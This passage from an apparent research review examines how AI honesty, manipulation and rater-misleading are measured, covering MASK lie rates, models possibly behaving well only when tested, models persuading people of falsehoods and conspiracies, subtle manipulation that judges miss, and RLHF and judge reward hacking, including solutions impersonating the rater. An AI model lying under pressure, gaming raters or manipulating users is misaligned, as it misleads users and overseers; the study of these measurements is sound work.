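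They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten replies was a lie. Llama 3.2 1B's rate rose from 13.1% to 35.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%, which cut the gap between them by more than half. When they used this stricter count and removed the items without a belief, honesty no longer correlated with computation. However, the stricter count has its own bias, since a model whose replies vary at random has ten chances to contradict itself.

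A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark* proposed ignoring evasions as well and dividing honest statements by honest statements plus lies. This reverses the ranking of two real models:

| | Honest | Lie | Evasion or no belief | 1 − P(Lie) | Honest / (honest + lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |

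The commenter calculated that the correlation between accuracy and honesty weakened from −72% to −57% with the new score. One of the researchers replied that both scores were valid, but that dropping different items for different models might make comparisons unfair. The researcher preferred to keep evasions in the denominator, since a model that always evades tells no explicit lies. The proposed ratio would give a perfect score to a model that evaded 99 questions and answered one honestly.

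As with conditional flip rates, evaluators can partly address the fairness concern by comparing models only on items where both have a stable belief. If evaluators published separate rates for honesty, lying, evasion and missing belief, readers could calculate any of these scores. Some developers already report more than one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both the ordinary score and a "normalized" one, which covers only cases where the evaluators can identify what the model knows. On the normalized score, which is the report's preferred measure, Meta's Code World Model got about 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 88.3%.

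A stricter belief check also tends to raise 1 − P(Lie), even if the model doesn't change, because it finds fewer beliefs. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* mentions that a widely available implementation of MASK had a stricter check than the original until its maintainers fixed it.

### Is a neutral answer a belief?

MASK counts an answer as a language model's belief if the model gives it consistently when asked repeatedly without pressure. This definition avoids the question of whether a model believes anything, and the repetition filters out most guesses. It is harder to tell whether the model still holds the belief, and means to deceive anyone, when it answers the pressure prompt.

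About a quarter of MASK's items have no neutral question. Instead, the pressure prompt states the facts, and the model is assumed to believe them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses one such item, in which the model is cast as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but surrounded its dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and racing pulse. MASK would count this as a lie, although the model seems to have been writing fiction.

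Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of them much less plausible than prompts collected from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers when asked who would write such prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have led the models to doubt the prompts. But if stronger models are better at recognising tests, they could behave well only when tested, and their honesty scores would rise with capability.

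Role-play could push the scores in the other direction. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49*, a newsletter that covered MASK, objected that more capable models may be better at adopting whatever role a prompt implies. If so, a larger model could contradict its neutral answers more often because it is better at role-play, and the lie rate would again partly measure a capability.

Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming this so persistently that they think its belief had changed. A contradiction between two conversations would then result from a change in belief, not a lie. This seems less of a problem for MASK, whose designers avoided prompts that present new evidence. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini after a MASK scenario that it could stop role-playing, it almost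 always went back to calling itself Gemini.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence that models know when they have said something false. After GPT-4o replied, they asked it whether it had lied, using a question designed to remove the pressure, and its answer agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model kept its belief. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive, because an actor with no intent to deceive would also admit afterwards that a line was untrue.

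Researchers at Anthropic, who reused MASK scenarios to study lie detection, reply that the model's intent doesn't matter. They consider it a failure, whatever it is called, if a model asserts one thing when asked neutrally, asserts the opposite under pressure and insists on it when challenged. This is a good answer for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, since a customer who believes the false statement is harmed whatever the model intended. It doesn't help much in comparing two generations of models, because the newer one may contradict itself more as a result of being better at playing roles. Smith and colleagues themselves note that MASK is meant to measure a model's overall propensity to lie, which requires less certainty about individual replies than training a lie detector does.

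### Misleading without lying

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as dishonest. Suppose a fund lost money in seven of the last ten years, and a model advising a client describes only the three good years. Everything it says matches its beliefs. If MASK were testing the proposition that the fund usually makes money, the judge might find no clear answer in the reply and record an evasion, which counts towards the honesty score. In the forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers acknowledged that such omissions manipulate what the user believes and that MASK doesn't distinguish them from harmless evasions. A model that had learned to replace lies with selective truths would therefore get a higher honesty score, even if it misled just as many clients.

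The honesty score also doesn't show how good a model is at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the imposter, a role that requires deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores and about average success, although the researchers had expected honest models to do badly.

The test also excludes flattery about matters of taste, because Ren and colleagues left out questions without a verifiable answer. A model that tells every user their poem is excellent has no truth T to contradict. But measuring honesty requires only S and B, so an evaluator could ask the model to rate the poem as a stranger's work, then check whether the rating rises when the user claims to have written it. The comparison would require care, since ratings of poems vary more than answers about poverty rates.

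xAI uses a related method that needs no answer key. It takes a real conversation, such as a question about UFO sightings, and makes two versions in which the user holds opposite beliefs. The score is the share of pairs in which the model's replies differ substantially. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, this rate hardly changed, going from 36% to 35%, although the MASK dishonesty rate fell from 43% to 27%. Users of the newer model were less likely to get an outright lie under pressure, but about as likely to get a reply shaped by their own opinion.

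## Does a model that persuades better manipulate more?

A model that persuades better does not necessarily manipulate more. In the largest experiments, models changed more minds when they supplied more facts, which honest advisers also do. But some of the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

An efficacy score can't show which method changed people's minds. Suppose two assistants each persuade 30 out of 100 people not to put all their savings into one company. One explains how often single companies fail, and the other invents a deadline. Both have an efficacy of 30%, but only the second manipulated people. To tell these cases apart, researchers have counted manipulative cues in the replies, checked the accuracy of the claims, and compared how well a model argues for true and false answers.

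### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, a position on a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments, as a baseline. The rest talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

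Under explicit steering, the model received instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it received the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive, but no cues. Participants then gave a second rating and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition and whether to donate part of their bonus.

An automated judge checked the replies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The cue rates cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated the judge only on those. The policy results follow, with outcome percentages calculated from the published counts.

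| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Participants on the model's side (or neutral) who moved strongly towards it | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Participants on the other side who switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the cue rate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two steered conditions. The extra cues could still have had a modest benefit, since the 95% interval for the difference in switching runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points.

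Across all three domains, the two steered conditions differed significantly in 3 of 12 comparisons, each time in favour of explicit steering. More participants moved strongly towards the model's side in finance (49% against 42%) and in health (59% against 50%), and more switched sides in health (55% against 41%). Nobody measured cue rates in these two domains, so the differences can't be attributed to the cues. Participants in the health conversations also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5 against 2.78), so it may have been more effective partly because it seemed better informed. The instruction not to deceive may also have made the other version less persuasive.

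Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more change. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. A model may also use guilt because a participant is already resisting, in which case guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little.

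The same model also had different effects in different countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An efficacy score therefore depends on the audience as well as the model, so scores for two generations of models are comparable only if both were tested on similar audiences.

Because the experiment tested only one model, it can't show whether models that persuade better also manipulate more. Manipulation in one setting is also a poor predictor of manipulation in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, including sales, bargaining and debate, and found no stable tendency to manipulate across them. Misrepresentation of future actions depended mostly on rewards and on how permissive the user was, while distortion of facts depended mostly on how difficult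 the manipulation was. Greater capability might therefore change how a model behaves in a debate but not in a negotiation.

### What makes models more persuasive

The best evidence on capability comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to persuade, and measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion, in percentage points, between participants who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who didn't.

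Model scale, measured by the computation used in training, had a moderate effect. Across all models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. Many of these models also differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the gain was 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

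Post-training could affect persuasiveness more than scale does. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computation. In one of the researchers' own training methods, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 candidate replies would be, and the system sent the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

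A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same post-training | +1.83 points | Higher in larger models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |
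| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.9 points |

Scale alone made models both more persuasive and more accurate, as one would expect if they knew more. The newer GPT-4o and the system that chose the replies it predicted would be most persuasive were more persuasive but less accurate. An evaluator who saw only the persuasion scores could not tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

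The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the gain. The most effective of eight prompting strategies was to tell the model to focus on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the density of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. Storytelling and appeals to a participant's moral values were less effective than the prompt for facts, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

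But the prompt for facts also reduced accuracy in the most persuasive models. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% inaccurate. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from roughly 0.9 to 6.6 per conversation, while accurate claims rose from roughly 4.7 to 15.5.

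The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people, though users who came away with six false beliefs were worse off in either case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, for a given total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. They also told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, and this did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

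The advantage of factual prompts may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same prompt in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly raised the effects of three other models. These figures are changes in the share of people who took the model's side, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' points. The choice of prompt can therefore change which model looks more persuasive.

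Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability drive a substantial increase in political persuasiveness. Every model they compared with campaign advertisements was more persuasive than the advertisements. On an immigration question, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points, Grok 4 by 18.8 and a human campaign video by 13.5. But persuasiveness did not follow capability closely across developers. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although its accuracy on a hard expert exam was about twice that of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Models from different developers differed in post-training as well as capability, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of either.

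### The same model arguing for truth and for falsehood

Like a truthfulness test, a fact-checker's score can't distinguish ignorance from indifference to the truth. Researchers can separate the two more clearly with a matched design, in which they choose questions with known answers and randomly assign the model to argue for the right or wrong answer.

Let T be the share of people who accept a model's answer when it is true, and F the share who accept it when it is false. Skills such as clear writing should raise both. If a newer model raises T from 70% to 80% and F from 40% to 50%, it is more persuasive in both cases, but the gap T − F stays at 30 points. If F instead rises to 70%, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and whether people accept an answer depends less on whether it is true.

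*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this design in a quiz with two options per question. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some with a human persuader, and some answered alone. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for winning people over. The bottom row of the table shows how often quiz takers would have chosen the assigned answer without a persuader.

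| | Assigned answer true | Assigned answer false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |
| Followed a human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| Chose that answer alone | 70.2% | 29.8% | 40.4 points |

Almost all of Claude's gap existed without any persuasion, because people already knew many of the answers. A gap of 43 points therefore says little about whether Claude argued better for the truth. Comparing accuracy with the people who answered alone is more informative. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction. (The published accuracy with a truthful Claude is 82.4%, lower than the 88.6% who followed it, although the two figures ought to coincide.)

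Relative to its opportunities, Claude was clearly better at informing people than at misleading them. People working alone got 29.8% of answers wrong. A gain of 12.2 points corrects about 41% of those errors, while a loss of 15.1 points overturns about 22% of the right answers. Claude appears slightly better at misleading when the changes are compared in points because there were more right answers to overturn than errors to correct. An evaluator comparing two generations should therefore publish T, F and the results without a persuader, since the gap between T and F could support either conclusion on its own.

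Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by using claims people were undecided about. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left similar room to move in both directions. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

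An ordinary GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief by 11.9 points when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it debunked it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The model was the same, so the wider gap came from its instructions, not from a change in capability. Promotion became less effective partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote it. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its former effect.

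A further experiment used more recent models, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | Claims rated false when promoting | Rise in belief | Fall in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

The gap did not reflect how often these models made false claims. Gemini 3 Pro made the largest share of false claims, yet it was much more effective at debunking than at promoting. Claude Opus 4.6's share was about half that, and it raised belief the most. Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory and attempted to promote it in only 21.4% of conversations, so belief fell by 14.0 points. This shows that GPT-5.2 was largely unwilling to promote conspiracies, but not whether it could have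 done so effectively.

The matched design holds the model constant and, with random assignment, makes the participants comparable. It does not hold constant the evidence available for each side, what listeners already know, or the model's willingness to follow its assignment. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the last two matter a good deal. They asked students and paid online participants reasoning questions, then had GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argue for a true or a false answer. They pooled the conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record of accuracy could not bias the comparison. In these conversations, they estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points among people who were 90% confident. The same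 model could therefore show a large gap when tested on experts and none when tested on novices.

The model's arguments seem to create some of this advantage. In one set of trials without feedback, participants accepted the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. When the model gave only a one-line hint, the figures were 25% and 32%. If the true answers had looked more plausible on their own, participants should have accepted them more often with hints too. This comparison is less well controlled than the pooled one, because participants who received true answers had a consistently accurate adviser. Without feedback, however, that record had no detectable effect on their later trust.

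The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations where they had to argue for a false answer, but only once in 1,467 conversations where they argued for a true one. Their success rate was 8% when they conceded and 71% otherwise. Suppose a model concedes in 11% of its false assignments, as these models did when the participant disagreed at the start. Its success rate on them would be 0.11 × 8% + 0.89 × 71%, or about 64%. If its successor never conceded and argued no better, the rate would rise to 71%. The gap between true and false assignments would shrink by 7 points only because the new model followed instructions more reliably.

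On the same questions, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the cases where it was assigned to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5 conceded in none. The models in all three matched studies were told to argue for falsehoods, so a small gap shows how well a model can mislead on request. To learn how often it would mislead unprompted, an evaluator would need to compare its default behaviour with its instructed behaviour.

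### Manipulation that the judge misses

Counting cues has the opposite weakness from measuring belief change. If a more skilled model manipulates more subtly, the judge may miss the manipulation, so the measured rate could fall even though the behaviour hasn't improved.

On clear examples labelled by experts, Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 94.8% accurate and found 93.8% of the cues. On a harder set, its accuracy against human labels was only 57.3%. The harder set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it tested for false alarms on borderline replies but not for how many subtle cues both versions had missed.

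False alarms probably don't explain the main results. In simulated conversations where the model was instructed to help someone decide without steering them, the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies. Misses are harder to rule out. For example, a judge that never raises a false alarm might still catch 95% of blatant manipulation but only 40% of subtle manipulation.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
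| Replies with blatant manipulation | 18% | 5% |
| Replies with subtle manipulation | 2% | 20% |
| Actual rate | 20% | 25% |
| Measured rate | 17.9% | 12.8% |

The actual rate of manipulation has risen by a quarter, but the measured rate has fallen by more than a quarter. Users of the new model are exposed to more manipulation and are less likely to notice it.

A fixed list of cues can produce the same error even if the judge applies it perfectly. None of the eight cues covers selective use of true facts, which Costello and colleagues found to be effective. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the ordinary GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.5 points. A fact-checker would find little wrong in these conversations, and a judge looking for appeals to guilt or false urgency might find none.

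Jones and colleagues observed a shift of this kind between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for false answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%, while outright false statements stayed almost level at 96% and 97%. Counting only flattery would make GPT-5 look much better, and counting only misleading statements would make it look worse. The two models talked with different groups of people, which may account for some of the change. Human coders also agreed less on misleading statements, the behaviour that increased, than on any other category. Their agreement score was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for the other categories.

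A more capable judge may not solve the problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that automated scores may miss the most nuanced or novel tactics. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested detectors of hidden intentions in model outputs and found that methods that performed well under controlled conditions failed in open-ended ones. Neither larger judges nor judges that reasoned before answering closed the gap.

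Evaluators can estimate how much manipulation a judge misses by having experts read a random sample of the replies it passed. In the example above, experts who could recognise every subtle case would find about 8 manipulative replies in 300 passed replies from the old model and about 42 in 300 from the new one, showing that the improvement was false. Real experts are less reliable. On a small sample of Akbulut and colleagues' hard cases, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a similar scale, and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below zero. Until experts can agree on which replies are manipulative, a falling cue rate is better evidence about blatant manipulation than about manipulation as a whole.

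## How can one tell a misled rater from one who saw better work?

Only an independent check of correctness can tell a misled rater from one who saw better work. Approval rises both when a model's work improves and when its mistakes become harder to notice, and a rater who misses a mistake gives the same high rating as one who has seen good work. This ambiguity matters most when approval is the training reward. People may not even hold their verdicts firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

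### Approval compared with correctness

Suppose an answer key or a set of software tests sorts a model's outputs into right and wrong. Let c be the share of outputs that are right and t the share of right outputs that raters accept. Let f be the rater's false positive rate, which is the number of wrong outputs accepted divided by the number of all wrong outputs. Then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

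approval − correctness = (1 − c) × f − c × (1 − t)

The second equation, which Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, applies to model raters, takes the wrong outputs that raters accepted and subtracts the right ones that they rejected. Here is an invented model with two possible successors:

| | Correct (c) | Right outputs accepted (t) | False positive rate (f) | Approval | Approval − correctness |
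|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 10 points |
| Successor with better work | 67% | 90% | 30% | 70% | 3 points |
| Successor with more convincing errors | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

Approval is the same for both successors, but its difference from correctness shrinks for one and doubles for the other.

The difference between approval and correctness can also mislead. If the old model explained its right answers more clearly, so that raters accepted all of them, the difference would grow from 10 to 15 points even though raters accepted no more wrong answers. The difference can also be zero because two kinds of mistake cancel. If half the outputs are right, and raters accept 20% of the wrong ones and reject 20% of the right ones, approval and correctness are both 50%, although raters wrongly accepted one output in ten. The false positive rate has neither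 problem, but it doesn't measure how many outputs were wrong.

### Time-limited human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured these quantities before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters hired online could see the passage and had three minutes per question. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

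The training used proxies for the raters' verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves. For the questions, the reward came from a reward model, which is trained to imitate human ratings. One version of it was trained on judgements of similar arguments, the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

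| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate, before → after | Wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval did not come from better work. The raters did not become careless either. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

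Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the earlier and the trained version of the model had got wrong, much like the shared-item comparison for flip rates. However, the two versions could make different errors on the same question. On the same programming problem, the earlier version's program often failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained version's passed all of the rater's tests. The trained version also split its code into fewer small functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. In one pair, the trained version's program was further from correct, passing only 26.8% of the full test suite compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's, yet the rater's own tests exposed errors only in the earlier version's program.

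As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than training as such, caused most of the effect. The comparison is less clear for the passage questions, because training on correctness did not improve the explanations and raters often chose "unsure", which counts as not accepting the answer.

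### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and reran one of its three experiments, the one that used passage questions and the general reward. They report that the reward model never saw the passage and that the model being trained saw only a short fragment from its opening. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the fragments lacked the information needed to answer. A model trained this way can't learn to be right more often, so it can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. When they ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

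They then supplied the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

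Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they left out the passage deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and they point out that common training software also cuts long inputs. However, the original paper mentions neither feature and describes its training as standard.

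The critique weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training has an effect of this size. It doesn't overturn the measurements on people, because the raters had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part. The critique also affects the programming result less. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

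### Model raters

Most of the more recent evidence comes from experiments in which a language model is the rater. Zhou trained Qwen3 4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on similar problems against raters of various sizes. In each experiment, the rater saw the solution but not the correct answer.

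| Model in training | Rater | Correct, before → after | Accepted, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (Zhou) | Itself | 21% → 20% | 72% → 94% | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (Wang) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (Wang) | Qwen 2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (Wang) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

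Wang's false positive rates come from the training problems, and the other figures come from separate test problems. The weakest rater came to accept 100% of answers, while the share of correct answers fell to 9%. Stronger raters missed fewer errors, but even the 7B rater came to accept almost half of the wrong answers. Size alone doesn't guarantee that a rater will catch errors, since raters of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely in how many they missed.

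Both studies include a control trained on correct answers. In Zhou's, approval hardly moved relative to correctness, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In Wang's, the larger of the two models gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5B model in the table made no detectable gain. The training run may have been too short for the 0.5B model to learn much, so its flat accuracy under the 7B rater doesn't show that the rater's approval diverted it from learning; the jump in the false positive rate is better evidence.

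A second rater doesn't provide an independent check if it falls for the same errors. Zhou showed the trained model's answers to raters that weren't used in its training. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers from before the training and 92% of those from after it, and the larger Qwen3 14B accepted 57% and 77%. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the model being trained, approval and correctness diverged in only three of five runs.

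In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much stronger model. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash-Lite as rater. The reward kept rising while accuracy and the rater's agreement with the answer key fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained passages impersonating the rater or another participant. Adding a critic trained to argue against each solution kept the rater's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to persuade the rater through length alone.

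All of these measurements need an answer key, which doesn't exist for most advice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference. Models trained with Qwen3 4B as the judge quickly earned higher rewards from it, but gpt-oss-120b rated them only slightly better than before. A stronger model is still an imperfect substitute for an answer key. The same paper describes a model that scored well on a benchmark with an automated judge partly by redefining the user's request to suit its answer.

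*Machine Bullshit* (2025) counts misleading language directly. After feedback training, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, and misleading phrasing became more common. On questions about politics, for example, vague qualifiers increased by about 9.8%. These results show that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but they don't show that the language caused the higher ratings.

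### A higher rate from a better model

The difference between the approval rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong outputs, so it tends to make capable models look less misleading. When Zhou let the 4B model reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the difference after training was only 8.6 points, although the rater still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

The false positive rate can have the opposite bias, because a better model may stop making the mistakes that are easy to spot. In this invented example, raters miss 10% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones, whichever model made them, and they accept 90% of correct outputs.

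| Per 100 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 30 | 3 |
| Hard errors | 10 | 9 |
| All errors | 40 | 12 |
| Easy errors accepted | 3 | 0.3 |
| Hard errors accepted | 6 | 5.4 |
| All errors accepted | 9 | 5.7 |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Approval − correctness | +3 points | −3.1 points |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 14.3% | 6.7% |

The false positive rate doubles even though the new model presents each kind of error just as the old one did. People who rely on accepted outputs are better off, because fewer than half as many of those outputs are wrong. But the higher rate means that reviewers catch a smaller share of the new model's mistakes.

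Real models show a similar shift. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had model raters check solutions by models of differing ability, and the raters missed more of the stronger models' errors. Weak models contradicted themselves and made other surface errors, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The effect remained when the models were compared only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once.

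A better model may not lose its easy errors as neatly as in the example. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that larger and more heavily trained models still got some questions wrong that people find easy. Errors on easy questions can also be hard to spot, so the mix of errors has to be measured rather than assumed.

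In the human experiment by Wen and colleagues, unlike in the example, correctness barely changed, so the higher false positive rate meant that raters accepted more wrong answers and were worse off. But part of the increase may reflect a change in the kinds of mistakes the model made. The trained coding model made fewer of the common mistakes that raters look for first, so other mistakes must have taken their place.

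### Remedies and their limits

Evaluators can match errors by difficulty by calculating the false positive rate separately for easy and hard errors, then averaging the two rates with the same weights for both models. With the old model's weights of 75% easy and 25% hard, both models in the example have a rate of 22.5%. If the new model also writes more convincingly, so that raters miss 20% of its easy errors and 80% of its hard ones, its unadjusted rate is 65% and its matched rate is 35%. A change in the mix of easy and hard errors can't explain the rise from 22.5% to 35%.

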